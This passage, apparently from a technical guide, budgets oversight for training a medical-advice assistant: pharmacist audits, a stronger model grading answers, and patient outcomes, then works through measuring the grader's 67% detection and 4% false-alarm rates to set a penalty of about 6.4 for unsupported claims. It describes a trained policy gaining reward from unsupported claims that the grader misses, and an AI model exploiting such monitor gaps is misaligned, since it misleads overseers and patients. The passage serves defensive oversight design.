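| Pharmacists | 4,400 | $50 | $220,000 | One day per round for 28 people |
| Patient outcomes | 1,540 | $20 | $30,800 | Months |

The total is about $407,000. Having the stronger model audit every answer would cost about $3 million, and having pharmacists do the 5% audit would cost nearly $25 million.

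The outcomes arrive too late to affect this run. The developer uses them to compare 770 patients who used the new assistant with 770 who used the old one. If the pharmacists rate the new assistant's answers much higher but its patients do no better, the pharmacists' criteria are missing something, and the developer should revise them before the next run.

The pharmacists' main job is to measure the stronger model's errors so that the developer can set the penalty. In each round they check 200 answers that it failed and 200 that it passed. Suppose it fails 140 of every 1,000 answers. The pharmacists find that 75% of the failed answers and 6% of the passed ones really are faulty. Of every 1,000 answers, that makes 105 faulty ones that the model caught and about 52 that it missed, so its detection rate is 67%. It also failed 35 of about 843 sound answers, a false-alarm rate of 4%. With a gain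 of 0.2 from an unsupported claim, the break-even penalty is

*F* = 0.2 / (0.05 × (0.67 − 0.04)) = 6.4

A developer who assumed that the stronger model was always right would have set the penalty at 4, and unsupported claims would still have increased the policy's expected reward. The figure of 6.4 applies only if the trainer doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. The developer also has to measure the rates again each round because the policy's faults change.

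Based on the sample of 200, between about 3.5% and 10% of all passed answers could be faulty, which puts the break-even penalty between 5.4 and 8.0. Uncertainty about the failed answers moves the penalty only between about 6.1 and 6.7. Any extra expert hours should therefore go to checking answers that the stronger model passed.
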